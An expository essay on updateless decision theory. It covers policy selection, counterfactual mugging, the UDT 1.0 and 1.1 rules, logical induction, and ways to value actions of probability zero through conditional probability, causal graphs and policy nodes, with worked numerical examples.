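# Counterfactual conditioning and policy selection in updateless decision theory

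## Policies, observations and the two updateless rules

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its circumstances. In most other theories, the agent first updates its beliefs on the evidence and then picks the best remaining option. An updateless agent still responds to evidence, since its plan can prescribe one action for rain and another for sun, but it evaluates the plan using the beliefs it started with. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, and much of the later work has appeared only on forums or in draft manuscripts.

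Updateless decision theory compares how well things would go under each of an agent's possible plans, only one of which the agent will carry out. The hard part is valuing the others, because an agent that can work out its own choice has reason to give every alternative a probability of zero.

### The parts of a decision problem

The usual measure of an option is its expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, this is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is, and its probability may depend on the option. In the standard puzzles, a dollar counts as one unit of utility.

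The remaining terms and notation follow *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). An observation, o, is all the information on which the agent acts, including its memory. A(o) is the set of actions available to the agent at o. A policy, π, assigns an action to every possible observation, like a table with one row per observation. A single row, "at observation o, do a", is a policy point, written π(o) = a. The prior, p, is the agent's probability distribution before any observation.

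Suppose the morning sky is cloudy with probability 0.4 and clear with probability 0.6. Rain follows 70% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. With two observations and two actions, there are four policies. "Carry if cloudy, leave if clear" has an expected value of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6 under the prior. The expected value is 8 for always carrying, 6.6 for never carrying, and 6 for carrying only when the sky is clear.

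An agent that looked at the sky, updated its probabilities and then chose would behave in the same way. Each observation contributes one term to the sum, its probability times the value of the action taken on seeing it, and each action appears only in its own term. Maximizing the sum is therefore the same as maximizing each term separately.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, makes the same point with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw the agent announces a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The policy with the highest average score is to announce the fraction of red among the remaining balls: 5/10 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian would reach the same probabilities by updating, but this agent finds them by looking for the best policy,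 without updating.

### Counterfactual mugging

The two procedures give different results when something in the world depends on what the agent would do at an observation it may never make. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gave the example that discussions of the theory have used ever since. Demski and colleagues' version, which uses smaller sums and swaps the sides of the coin, is easier to calculate with.

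Omega, an honest being who predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $100 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows these rules.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 |
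| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the flip, paying is the better policy. If the coin then lands heads, an agent that updates drops the tails column, compares −$10 with $0, and refuses to pay. Demski and colleagues note that this is the advice of both leading theories, causal decision theory (which judges an act by what it brings about) and evidential decision theory (which judges it by what it would indicate). An updateless agent still sums over both columns, so it pays the $10.

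Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent can't have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if it failed to pay, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The deal never recurs, so a reputation for paying is worthless. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically all parallel worlds, so almost no counterparts of the agent would gain from its paying. The stakes in his version are $100 and $10,000, which gives the policy of paying an expected value of $4,950. He ends by asking readers whether giving up the money counts as winning.

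Some people said they would not pay. One objector to Nesov's post pointed out that the coin has already landed on the losing side and that paying now cannot raise the chance of a prize. Both points are true, and defenders of the updateless view accept them. They reply that someone who wants to be the kind of agent that pays when asked has to pay when asked, and that before the flip everyone has reason to want this. The two sides disagree about whether a policy that was good in advance still binds an agent who has since learned that it is on the paying side, and more calculation will not settle that question.

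In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the forum contributor AlephNeil tries to make the updateless answer look ordinary by replacing Omega's prediction with a second appearance of the player. In this version, somebody asks the player for $10 without revealing the coin. Saying yes loses $10 if the coin shows heads and gains $100 if it shows tails. Even an agent that updates says yes, because being asked is no evidence about the coin. AlephNeil holds that the two games are the same for the purposes of choice, provided one grants that there is no difference in principle between a person and an automaton that functions identically. The simplification won't persuade readers who don't grant this.

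The verdict also depends on what the prior contains. Another objection under Nesov's post introduces a second being, No-mega, who pays people predicted to *refuse* Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise, and No-mega's prize is also $100, then the policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − r) and the policy of refusing is worth 100r. Paying is therefore better only when r is below 9/29, or about 0.31. Defenders answered that an agent in the original story knows it faces Omega and has no particular reason to expect a No-mega. That seems right, but the objection still shows that an updateless agent keeps every oddity of its starting beliefs, because later evidence never corrects them.

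### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Dai's 2009 post treats the agent as a program, S, and the world as a larger program that calls S at one or more places. S receives an input, which stands for all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. For each possible output, S forms a probability distribution over the ways the world program could run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. If S returns a given output on a given input, every part of the world that runs S or a logically equivalent program on that input gets the same output. This includes Omega's model of the agent, so a choice made on heads can bear on what happens on tails with no signal passing between them.

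Omega need not be a perfect predictor, either. Dai requires only that choosing to pay make a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". In the $10 game with a fair coin, paying costs $5 on average and gains $50 times the increase in the probability that Omega predicts payment, so the increase must exceed ten percentage points. With Nesov's stakes, which Dai also uses, the threshold is one point.

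In the notation of Demski and colleagues, Dai's first rule, now known as UDT 1.0, reads:

π∗(o) = argmax over a ∈ A(o) of E(u | π∗(o) = ⌜a⌝)

"Argmax" means the item that gives the highest value, u is utility, and E is the expectation under the prior p. The agent maximizes the conditional value of the policy point, which is the expected utility under the prior, given that this line belongs to the agent's own policy. The formula uses the observation o only to pick out the line of the table to fill in. The agent never replaces p with its beliefs after seeing o, and this is all that "updateless" means.

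In February 2010 Dai published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. He had been taking for granted that an agent which chose each output well would end up with the best overall strategy, and he had now found what looked like a counterexample. The corrected rule, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table in one maximization:

π∗ = argmax over π ∈ Π of E(u | π∗ = ⌜π⌝)

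Π is the set of all policies, each of which assigns an action to every possible observation. The agent selects the best policy in Π and, when it receives an observation, takes the action that policy assigns. This requires a much larger search than evaluating observation-action pairs individually, since ten observations with two actions each give 1,024 policies but only twenty pairs.

Demski and colleagues stipulate that inside the expectation in both formulas, π∗ is a symbol in the agent's own language, its name for whatever its policy happens to be. The condition "π∗(o) = red" then amounts to "I press red". They do this because an outsider may know that the agent in fact presses a green button at o. To that outsider, "π∗(o) = green" is trivially true and "π∗(o) = red" is a contradiction, so an expected utility given the latter seems meaningless. The agent can still consider both conditions,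 just as a pupil who hasn't yet done exercise 7 can ask what follows if the answer is 12 or if it is 15, though arithmetic rules out at least one of these. The phrase "the answer to exercise 7" refers to a number without revealing it, and "my policy" works in the same way. The corner quotes around a and π, by contrast, mark a slot that the maximization fills with an explicit description, either a named action or a written-out table.

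An agent may, on this reading, be quite certain that it does whatever UDT 1.0 recommends and still not know which action that is. But the reading protects the formula only for as long as the agent's ignorance lasts. (The formulas also define π∗ in terms of itself. Demski and colleagues regard this as harmless, since a program can contain a description of its own code.)

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restated both rules in purely mathematical form, which makes it easy to see what each one takes as given. UDT 1.0 requires the user to supply a function that takes an input, an output and a possible history of the world programs, and returns the probability of that history if the algorithm gave that output on that input. For UDT 1.1, the function takes a whole input-output table in place of the input and the output. Dai called this function "mathematical intuition".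 It must give a proper probability distribution for every output or table, including those the agent will never choose, and neither Dai nor McAllister says how to build it.

### The red and green buttons

The two rules differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red button and a green one. It presses one, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is the second time, and presses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds $5, and a mixed pair nothing. The agent knows these payoffs both times.

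Since the agent can tell the first occasion from the second, there are two observations and hence two policy points. Write w(a, a′) for the expected utility of pressing a on one occasion and a′ on the other:

| w(a, a′) | Other press green | Other press red |
|---|---|---|
| This press green | $10 | $0 |
| This press red | $0 | $5 |

An agent running UDT 1.0 chooses one row and has to rely on its beliefs about the column. Suppose it thinks the other press is red with probability q, whichever button it presses now. Green is then worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth 5q, so it presses red whenever q exceeds 2/3. At q = 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. If the agent has the same belief on both occasions, it presses red twice and collects $5. It falls into this trap even though its belief is accurate. The other press is red, and switching only one press to green would lose the $5.

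Under UDT 1.1 the agent compares four complete tables, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and selects the one with green in both entries. It doesn't need the probability q, because each table specifies the other press.

The failure of UDT 1.0 depends on the prior, specifically on the clause "whichever button it presses now". If the agent were sure that its two presses match, green would be worth $10 and red $5, and UDT 1.0 would choose correctly. It also chooses correctly if the two occasions look identical, as Demski and colleagues remark, because there is then only one observation and a single policy point determines both presses.

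Correlation does not always help. In the game that prompted Dai's correction, two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and succeed only if they return *different* outputs, A and B. Under UDT 1.0, each copy considers only its own output. If it has no view about the other copy, A and B tie, and two copies that break ties in the same way will both return A and lose. Believing that the other copy reasons the same way makes things worse. Under UDT 1.1, two tables win, "A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse. These also tie, but both copies run the same search over the same list of tables, so any fixed tie-breaking rule gives them the same table. Each copy then returns the output listed for its own input.

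In defence of UDT 1.0, some agents that follow it do win the game. The rule allows an agent to believe from the start that it returns B on input 2, and given that belief it will return A on input 1. Likewise, if it believes that it returns A on input 1, it will return B on input 2. But whoever wrote the prior containing these beliefs must have already solved the coordination problem, and the same freedom in the prior also allows the agent that presses red twice. UDT 1.1 depends less on having a lucky prior, at least where the conditional value of each complete table is as clear as it is in these two games.

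### Logical uncertainty and the logical inductor

An agent's policy follows from its code and prior, rather than from some hidden fact about the world. The agent may have full access to both and still be uncertain about its policy because it hasn't finished the computation. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows, but that one has not yet computed, is called logical uncertainty. A stock example is whether a particular 300-digit number is prime. In 2009, Dai called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem, and his "mathematical intuition" was a placeholder for a solution.

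Ordinary probability theory gives little help, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth from the start. One traditional defence of its axioms is the Dutch book argument: if someone's degrees of belief break the axioms, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that are each acceptable by those beliefs but together guarantee a loss. Demski and colleagues point out a hidden assumption, that the bookmaker normally sees every logical consequence of the bettor's beliefs. A bookmaker with a fast primality test could take money from anyone without one, but that would hardly show that the bettor was irrational.

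Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, relaxes the demand by requiring only that beliefs resist *easy* exploitation. It treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's current probability. A trader is a procedure that reads the prices each day and places orders. It exploits the market if its winnings can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a procedure that sets prices so that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

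If a quick program can list an endless series of true sentences, one per day, and the market keeps pricing each new one at 40 cents, a trader who buys one share a day stands to make 60 cents on every sentence, with no limit on the total. A logical inductor rules out such unlimited profit, so its prices for new sentences in the series must approach $1, even if proving each sentence separately would take far longer than a day.

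The guarantee concerns the long run, so a logical inductor can set foolish prices for any finite period without violating it. This is tolerable for most purposes, but it is a problem for an updateless agent, which grades its policies by its earliest beliefs, because a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible" and say that logical induction as it stands does not support a suitable version of UDT.

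Prices also yield conditional probabilities. The probability of X given Y is the price of "X and Y" divided by the price of "Y". If the agent's beliefs are prices, the conditional value of pressing red is therefore a ratio whose denominator is the price of "I press red". That price may be zero if the market price of "I press green" is high enough.

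## Two ways probability zero enters an updateless choice

Probability theory normally defines the probability of B given A as a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A). For example, if a fair die has come up even, the probability that it shows a six is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. When P(A) is zero, P(A and B) is also zero, because "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. The ratio is then 0/0, which is undefined because every number x satisfies x × 0 = 0. Conditional expected utility is an average weighted by these ratios, so it is undefined too.

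An updateless agent plans for situations it may never encounter and compares actions it may never perform, so its calculation could include observations or actions with probability zero. UDT divides by the probability of an action but never by the probability of an observation.

### An observation the agent never makes

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega decides whether to put money in a closed box by predicting whether the agent will also take a smaller prize. Transparent Newcomb is a variant in which the agent can see into both boxes. Suppose the small box always holds $100, and Omega puts $1,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind *on seeing the large one empty*. The agent then looks and takes either both boxes or only the large one.

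| Policy if the large box is full | Policy if it is empty | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | Leave the small box | Full | $1,100 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | Full | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $100 |
| Leave the small box | Take both | Empty | $100 |

Agents who would leave the small box if they saw that the large one was empty never see it empty. Their policy for that case is still worth at least $900 to them, because Omega consults it.

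Demski's essay *Coherent Care*, online by April 2026, uses Transparent Newcomb to argue for UDT. (In its stated rule, Omega checks what the agent would do on seeing a *full* box, but its analysis concerns the empty one. Demski lists both versions in a footnote and writes that the differences matter little to most theories.) The essay also suggests a way to understand how an unused line of a policy can matter. It treats a decision problem as a function that takes in the agent's decision procedure and returns a world. To produce that world, the function may run the procedure on any situation, including ones that do not occur in the world it returns, and Omega's forecast is one such run.

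An evidential agent that updates evaluates leaving the small box by its expected utility given that the agent sees the large box empty *and* leaves the small one. With a perfect Omega this combination never happens, so its probability is zero and the expected utility is undefined. UDT 1.0 conditions on the agent's policy instead, using the statement π(empty) = leave, which is true in the top two rows of the table, where the large box is full. If the prior gives each of the four policies a probability of 1/4, leaving is worth (1,100 + 1,000)/2 = $1,050 and taking is worth $100. This calculation doesn't use the probability of seeing an empty box.

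A little noise makes the updating agent's values defined again but doesn't change its choice. Suppose Omega errs once in a hundred times, and the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is full. Leaving the small box when the large one is empty then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,100 + 0.01 × 0 = $1,089, while taking it has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,100 = $110. UDT still recommends leaving it. An agent that updates on seeing the empty box compares $100 with nothing and takes the $100. The dispute over updating therefore doesn't depend on the ratio being undefined.

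If an agent believes that Omega predicts perfectly, has a policy of leaving the small box, and sees that the large box is empty, then either something it believed is false or the agent is itself part of Omega's forecast. *Coherent Care* considers a version of the puzzle that allows for the second possibility. The agent in that version knows only that it sees what *appears* to be a full box, and its beliefs must allow that it might be imaginary. An agent that updates may then have the information it needs to choose well, but it also needs a theory of how likely it is to exist only in someone's prediction.

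### What "I do a if I see o" means

The calculation for UDT assumed a prior over the agent's whole policy, including the lines it never uses. Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, gave the agent a prior P only over what it observes, what it does and whether it wins. If this agent updates on an observation o, it picks the action a with the highest P(win | o and a). An updateless agent should condition on "a, if o" without conditioning on o, but "a, if o" is not an event in this prior. It specifies what the agent does in worlds where it sees o, but it is unclear how conditioning on it should change the probabilities of all the other worlds.

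Garrabrant looked for the distribution Q closest to P under which action a is certain given observation o. He measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)), which is not symmetric between P and Q. He had three candidates for Q, because the result depends on the direction of the divergence and on how one takes a limit when the divergence becomes infinite. Two of them agree in his example, where the observation and the action are independent, each has two equally likely values, and the condition is "a₁, if o₁".

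| World | Before | Read as an implication | Read as a conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ and a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| o₁ and a₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| o₂ and a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| o₂ and a₂ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

On the implication reading, the condition means "either I don't see o₁, or I do a₁". The agent deletes the one world that violates it and scales up the rest, so the probability of o₁ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. On the conditional reading, the agent moves all of the deleted world's probability to the world where it sees o₁ and does a₁, so the probability of o₁ stays at 1/2. Garrabrant chose the conditional reading, arguing that choosing an action should not change how likely the observation was.

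The implication reading can also make an agent prefer an action merely because it is unlikely to take it. Suppose the agent sees o half the time. It always wins when it doesn't see o, and wins half the time when it does, whatever action it takes. On seeing o, it expects to do a₁ with probability 0.9 and a₂ with probability 0.1. Conditioning on "a₁, if o" as an implication gives a 76% chance of winning, while "a₂, if o" gives 95%. The actions are equally good, but conditioning on the unlikely one excludes more of the worlds in which o occurs, where the agent wins less often.

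The conditional reading avoids this, but at a price that becomes clear when one writes out the chance of winning:

Q(win) = P(o) × P(win | o and a) + P(not o, and win)

Only the first term depends on the action, so whenever P(o) is above zero, the agent ranks its actions exactly as it would after updating on o. In counterfactual mugging it would refuse to pay, since nothing it does on heads can change what happens on tails. Garrabrant noticed this problem in Transparent Newcomb, where an agent that reasons this way believes it can never affect what it sees. He suggested counting the agent in Omega's head as a second instance and imposing the condition on both at once, so that one instance can change what the other observes. He found this unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are.

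Demski and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their prior assigns a probability to the sentence "π∗(o) = a" itself. The prior can then connect Omega's forecast directly to that sentence, without a list of copies, but it can also assign the sentence probability zero.

### An action the agent never takes

Suppose an agent in Transparent Newcomb is certain it would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. Under UDT 1.0, it compares the value of taking the small box, $100, with the value of leaving it, which is 0/0, so the rule gives no recommendation. An agent that is certain it would leave the small box does better, getting $1,100, but it can't confirm that leaving is the better choice because the value of taking is undefined.

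The problem is worse when an agent chooses whole policies. With ten observations and two actions at each, an agent that is certain of its policy can evaluate ten of its twenty policy points, but only one of the 1,024 complete policies that UDT 1.1 compares.

*Coherent Care* gives a reason to think that an agent with accurate beliefs would have this kind of certainty. The essay argues that for a decision problem to be a fair test of a decision procedure, the beliefs given to the procedure should match what happens when it runs. One version of this requirement, which the essay calls observation calibration, is that at each observation the agent's probabilities must equal the true probabilities given that observation.

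The motivating case is the Smoking Lesion. A genetic lesion causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, so smokers get more cancer although smoking does them no harm. Under causal decision theory, the agent should smoke. But an agent that knows it follows causal decision theory also knows that it will smoke with or without the lesion. It must reject either the statistics or their application to itself, so it cannot face the problem as described with accurate beliefs. An agent can face Transparent Newcomb with accurate beliefs, since Omega can run any procedure and fill the box accordingly.

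Calibration applies to beliefs about actions too. If a procedure never presses the red button at some observation, the true probability of its pressing red there is zero, and a calibrated agent agrees. Evidential decision theory then has no value for pressing red. Demski makes this point about agents that update, but UDT's formula has the same evidential form. A prior that is accurate about the agent's own policy will give probability zero to every line that isn't in it. (How an agent might come to know its policy, and whether it has to, is a further question.)

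The essay offers three solutions. One is that the agent never chooses an action with probability zero. Whoever sets the agent's beliefs can then make it do anything by assigning probability zero to every other action, and a careless prior can rule out good actions for no reason. Demski calls this a real defect and points to its counterpart in learning. An agent that starts out wrongly convinced that an action is catastrophic avoids it, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the belief.

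He is more favourable to the trembling hand, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability and each action's value is the limit as that probability goes to zero. This resembles exploration by an agent that learns from experience. It gives every action a value, but that value depends on how the trembles are related. In the two-button example, two greens earn $10, two reds $5 and a mixed pair nothing. For an agent certain of pressing red both times, the value of green tends to $0 if its hand slips independently at each press, because a slip to green is almost always paired with a red, whereas green is worth $10 if a single slip affects both presses.

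The remaining proposal exempts actions from the calibration requirement. Beliefs about which action the agent will take may be inaccurate, but beliefs about what happens *given* each action must still be right. For an action that the agent never takes, though, the true conditional probability is 0/0, so there is nothing for the belief to match. Running a different procedure in the same decision problem does not give a unique answer, because at least two procedures press green the first time. One then presses red and earns $0, and the other presses green again and earns $10.

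David Lewis would have objected to an earlier step. In a passage that *Coherent Care* quotes, he says decision theory should also be able to advise agents who are only partly rational, including those with imperfect self-knowledge. An agent that is unsure what it will do assigns positive probability to all its options, so its conditional probabilities are defined again. Demski answers that people who design an agent don't put flaws into it on purpose, and that even an agent without direct access to its own workings should learn how it tends to behave. He concedes that calibration is an idealization and that a realistic theory would replace it with guarantees about learning. It seems, then, that zeros for untaken actions follow from an ideal of accurate self-knowledge, which one can reject only by having the agent know less about itself than it could.

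### Making the conditional probability defined

Philosophers and economists studied how to condition on events of probability zero long before UDT. They were usually concerned with learning, since people sometimes discover that something they had ruled out has happened.

The most direct response is to require a *regular* probability function, which gives zero only to the impossible event. Earman's critical survey of the remedies, *Believing the Unbelievable*, raises two objections. First, ordinary probabilities cannot all be positive when there are more than countably many exclusive alternatives, such as the points where an infinitely sharp dart could land on a line. Second, the agent loses regularity as soon as it learns anything, because updating on F gives zero to everything incompatible with F. Neither objection has much force against an updateless agent with finitely many policies, because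 it has few alternatives to cover and keeps its original prior.

Suppose that agent's prior gives pressing green first a probability of one in a million. The other press might always or never be green in those cases, so the value of green can still be anything from $0 to $10. The agent's difficulty is that its evidence about all the other cases may not determine this value.

Another response reverses the order of definition. According to Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, the idea of taking conditional probability as primitive goes back to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Functions of this kind are known as Popper functions, and in the version that Earman discusses, P(E | F) exists for every F except the impossible event. For each fixed F it is an ordinary probability distribution that gives F itself probability 1.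 The different distributions are linked by a chain rule:

P(E | G) = P(E | F) × P(F | G), where E is part of F and F is part of G

If P(F | G) is positive, dividing the rule by it gives the ratio formula. If P(F | G) is zero, the rule becomes 0 = P(E | F) × 0, which any value of P(E | F) satisfies. In that case, the axioms guarantee that P(E | F) has a value but do not determine what it is.

Lexicographic probability also allows conditioning on events of probability zero, using a ranked list of distributions. Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed it in 1991 to analyze games. The agent compares options by expected utility under the top distribution, and goes to the next one only to break a tie. To condition on an event, it can use the highest distribution on the list that gives the event a positive probability. Halpern cites Hammond's result that conditional probability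 spaces are equivalent to a subclass of lexicographic systems when there are finitely many states and one may condition on any non-empty set of them.

In the button game, two legitimate lists with the same top distribution can lead to different actions. Suppose the top distribution is certain of two reds. If the second distribution is certain of one green press and one red, green has a conditional value of $0 and the agent presses red. If the second is certain of two greens, green has a conditional value of $10 and the agent presses green, even though it started out certain of pressing red.

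Requiring accurate beliefs as well as defined values excludes the second list, since an agent that is certain of red and then presses green was wrong about itself, but it does not guarantee the better outcome. For an agent certain of red, let r be the conditional probability that the other press is green if this one is. Green is then worth $10r and red $5, so for any r below 1/2 the agent presses red both times, as it expected, and earns $5. An agent certain of two greens is also accurate, whatever it believes about red, because red can never be worth more than $5, and this agent earns $10.

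Earman reaches a similar conclusion about learning. He calls it "empty advice" to tell someone to choose some full conditional probability, because there are many and the person wanted to know which. He says the same of infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, because where one suitable extension of the original probabilities exists, many do.

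Recent work in economics shows how these conditional beliefs can affect choices. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) studies agents who plan for events they are virtually certain won't happen. One example is a car maker in the early 2000s deciding whether to research batteries or fuel cells, convinced that neither will prove viable. If research costs it anything, it does none. But if a subsidy covers the full cost, it strictly prefers to investigate, because the technology might work after all. With the same subsidy, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer that assigned probability zero to viability would be indifferent.

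Siniscalchi calls such events implausible. An event is implausible if the agent would not risk even a small loss to bet on it, however large the prize. Beliefs given an implausible event are the limits of conditional probabilities along a sequence of probability distributions that give the event a small positive probability. The agent strictly prefers one plan to another only if it is eventually better along every sequence with the right limits. Some plans therefore remain unranked. For example, the car maker may have no view about whether batteries or fuel cells are the better long shot.

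This adds to the older theories a way to infer conditional beliefs from choices made in advance. Suppose the first round of research is free. If batteries prove viable, the firm can sell them for a profit of 10, or spend 5 on fuel-cell research and make a profit, after that cost, of 25 if both technologies work and 5 if only batteries do. Continuing to fuel cells is better than selling at once if the firm thinks fuel cells have more than a 1/4 chance of working given that batteries work. The firm's preference between the two plans therefore shows whether it puts that chance above or below 1/4, even though it gives working batteries a prior probability of zero. Siniscalchi proves that preferences that satisfy his axioms determine a unique system of conditional beliefs. Roger Myerson's earlier axioms, from 1986, had to take the agent's preferences under every condition as given, but no one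 can observe choices under two mutually exclusive conditions.

However, the uniqueness is relative to the agent. Siniscalchi describes one firm that gives fuel cells no chance if batteries work, and another that gives them an even chance. Both are certain beforehand that neither technology is viable. With the profits above, the first would sell batteries and the second would go on to fuel cells. Both firms satisfy every axiom, so the theory allows either choice.

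The method is also hard to apply to UDT. The car maker's surprises are facts about batteries that its research reveals but does not change, so they correspond to unexpected observations, whereas conditioning on an untaken action means conditioning on the agent's own choice. Moreover, Siniscalchi derives conditional beliefs from the agent's existing preferences among plans, but a UDT agent needs its conditional values to form those preferences.

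## Ways of giving a value to an action the agent will not take

The axioms of probability don't determine the value of an action the agent will not take. Decision theorists have tried to assign one using diagrams of what a choice influences, proofs about the agent's own program, occasional random trials, and an imaginary reward for doing something the environment failed to predict.

### Setting a node in a graph

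A causal graph represents a situation as a set of variables, or nodes, with arrows running from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes Judea Pearl's method for working out what an action would lead to. One cuts the arrows leading into the node for the agent's action, sets that node to the action a, and follows the remaining arrows forward to the agent's utility. Pearl calls this an intervention.

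Conditioning divides by the probability that the agent does a. An intervention discards that probability when it cuts the incoming arrows, so a probability of zero causes no problem, provided that the probability tables for the downstream variables are complete. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett writes the probability after an intervention as P(a, y, z) / P(a | z), where y is everything downstream of the action and z is everything else. For an action with probability zero this is 0/0, so the calculation has to use the tables directly, and they must include a row for the off-policy action, the one that the agent does not choose. Whoever builds the graph fills in that row from an understanding of how the world works, because beliefs about what will actually happen don't contain it.

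That understanding is disputed for a copy of the agent. Suppose two identical deterministic agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An ordinary causal graph has a separate node for each player's action, and setting one does not change the other. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating therefore has an expected value of 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is.

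Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a graph that also has a node for the algorithm that both players run. The agent sets this node to each action in turn, passes the change along the arrows, and picks the action that gives the highest expected utility. Both players' actions now change together, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. The method also covers an opponent whose action matches the agent's only 80% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating has the higher expected utility as long as the actions match more than 75% of the time.

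All of this requires the right graph, and Soares and Fallenstein have no general procedure for drawing one. The procedure would have to identify when two physical systems run the same algorithm, even if one is written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. It would also need a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects the others. An opponent that consults the agent's output 80% of the time is clearly affected, but it is less clear how to treat an algorithm that merely correlates with the agent's, or a player with a rough model of how the agent tends to behave.

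In the button game, the value of green depends on which graph is used. For an agent certain of pressing red twice, green is worth $0 if the two policy points have separate, unlinked nodes and $10 if one node controls both. Separate and shared trembles gave the same values, respectively. Setting a node is well defined in either graph, but this does not determine which graph to use.

### Where the policy node sits

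Barnett objects to nodes for the output of an algorithm. What a fixed mathematical function returns is a matter of logic, so to suppose that it returns something else is to suppose a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including an enormous utility for whichever action one likes. Barnett proposes that the agent instead suppose it had a different decision procedure, which is false but not contradictory. The resulting policy-based causal decision theory keeps to physical causes. Its graph contains a node for the agent's policy, with an arrow to the agent's act, and the value of an action is

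EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | do(policy = "takes a in this problem")) × U(outcome)

where "do" marks an intervention and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program this might be its original source code, even if someone wrote it on a napkin.

The thesis tests this definition on two versions of the twin game. In the first, a professor writes a precise algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. The whiteboard text is the policy node, and setting it changes both agents, so each should cooperate. In the second, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students, without communicating, happen to build identical agents. The policy node is now one student's design, and setting it does not change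 the twin, so each agent should defect. The two games have the same programs and payoffs and differ only in the history of the code. Barnett accepts this result, but it will be hard to accept for anyone who thinks that agents should cooperate with a copy *because* it is a copy, since the second pair get 1 each when they could have had 2.

Barnett traces a disagreement with Soares and Fallenstein to where the node is placed in time. In their example, a researcher holds a copy of an agent's original code. He can release a virus that costs him and the agent $150 each unless the agent pays him $100, and he releases it only if he is confident of being paid. After he has taken the copy, the agent can alter itself so that it will never pay. If the agent's choice does not affect the copy, the virus arrives with a fixed probability p. Altering itself then costs the agent $150p on average, while staying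 as it is costs $100p, so it does not alter itself. If the node is the original code, a choice never to pay also appears in the copy, so the researcher foresees the refusal and does not release the virus.

The value also depends on how much the policy node covers. Suppose a gym membership is worth $550 and costs $600, with a $100 discount for anyone who preregistered last year. The agent can't remember whether it preregistered, and assigns probability p to having done so. If its policy covers only whether to sign now, signing is worth 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50, and it should sign when p is above one half. If the policy also covers last year's preregistration, the best policy is "preregister and sign", worth $50, and the agent signs however unlikely it is to have preregistered. Barnett prefers the narrower policy, arguing that an agent unsure of a past act is treating that act as independent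 of the policy it now controls. That seems right for the gym. In the Smoking Lesion, though, Barnett worries that the line between the lesion and the policy it influences is arbitrary. If the lesion counts as part of the policy node, the agent appears to control whether it gets cancer, and it gives up smoking for no reason.

Intervening on the policy node does not by itself make an agent updateless. In Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent is asked to pay $5 if the coin lands tails, and receives $1,000,000 on heads if it would have paid on tails. If the coin stays fixed at tails when the policy node is set, refusing is better. If the coin is allowed to vary again, paying has an expected value of $499,997.50. Barnett argues for letting the coin vary, but as a further principle about which observations to ignore.

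### Searching for proofs

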